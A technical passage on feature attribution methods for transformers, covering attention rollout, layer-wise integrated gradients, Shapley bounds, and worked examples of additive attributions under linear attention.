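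For trained models, attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity to account for the skip connection, then multiplies the results (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*). *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) instead adapts the skip connection's share in each layer. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, this cut the error in the predicted influence of each position by about 85% compared with using fixed shares or none. Rollout still leaves out the output values, so it can't show whether a word raises or lowers the model's output.

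*IG-Lens* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a decoder's final readout, along straight segments from one layer's vector to the next. It proves exact conservation across all the layers, meaning that their contributions add up to the change in the probability of a chosen token. However, it assigns credit to layers at a single position, not to the input words. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead computes provable bounds on a neural network's exact Shapley values.

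Removing the softmax makes the algebra much easier. In the simplest form of linear attention, the score is the weight, so one head with a fixed query returns f = Σ s_t u_t. Each word's term no longer depends on the other words, so the output is additive. Deletion, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients with the (0, 0) placeholder all give s_t u_t, which is 3.22 for "good", −0.69 for "slow" and 4.39 for "superb". Gradient×Input gives twice these values.

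Adding layers reintroduces the interactions even here, because each new layer multiplies queries, keys and values that already depend on all the words. If we count the classification token as an input and leave out skip connections, the Gradient×Input scores sum to 3f after one layer and 9f after two. The closest published result is in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025), which gives an exact algorithm for the Shapley values of tensor networks and extends the analysis to linear recurrent networks.
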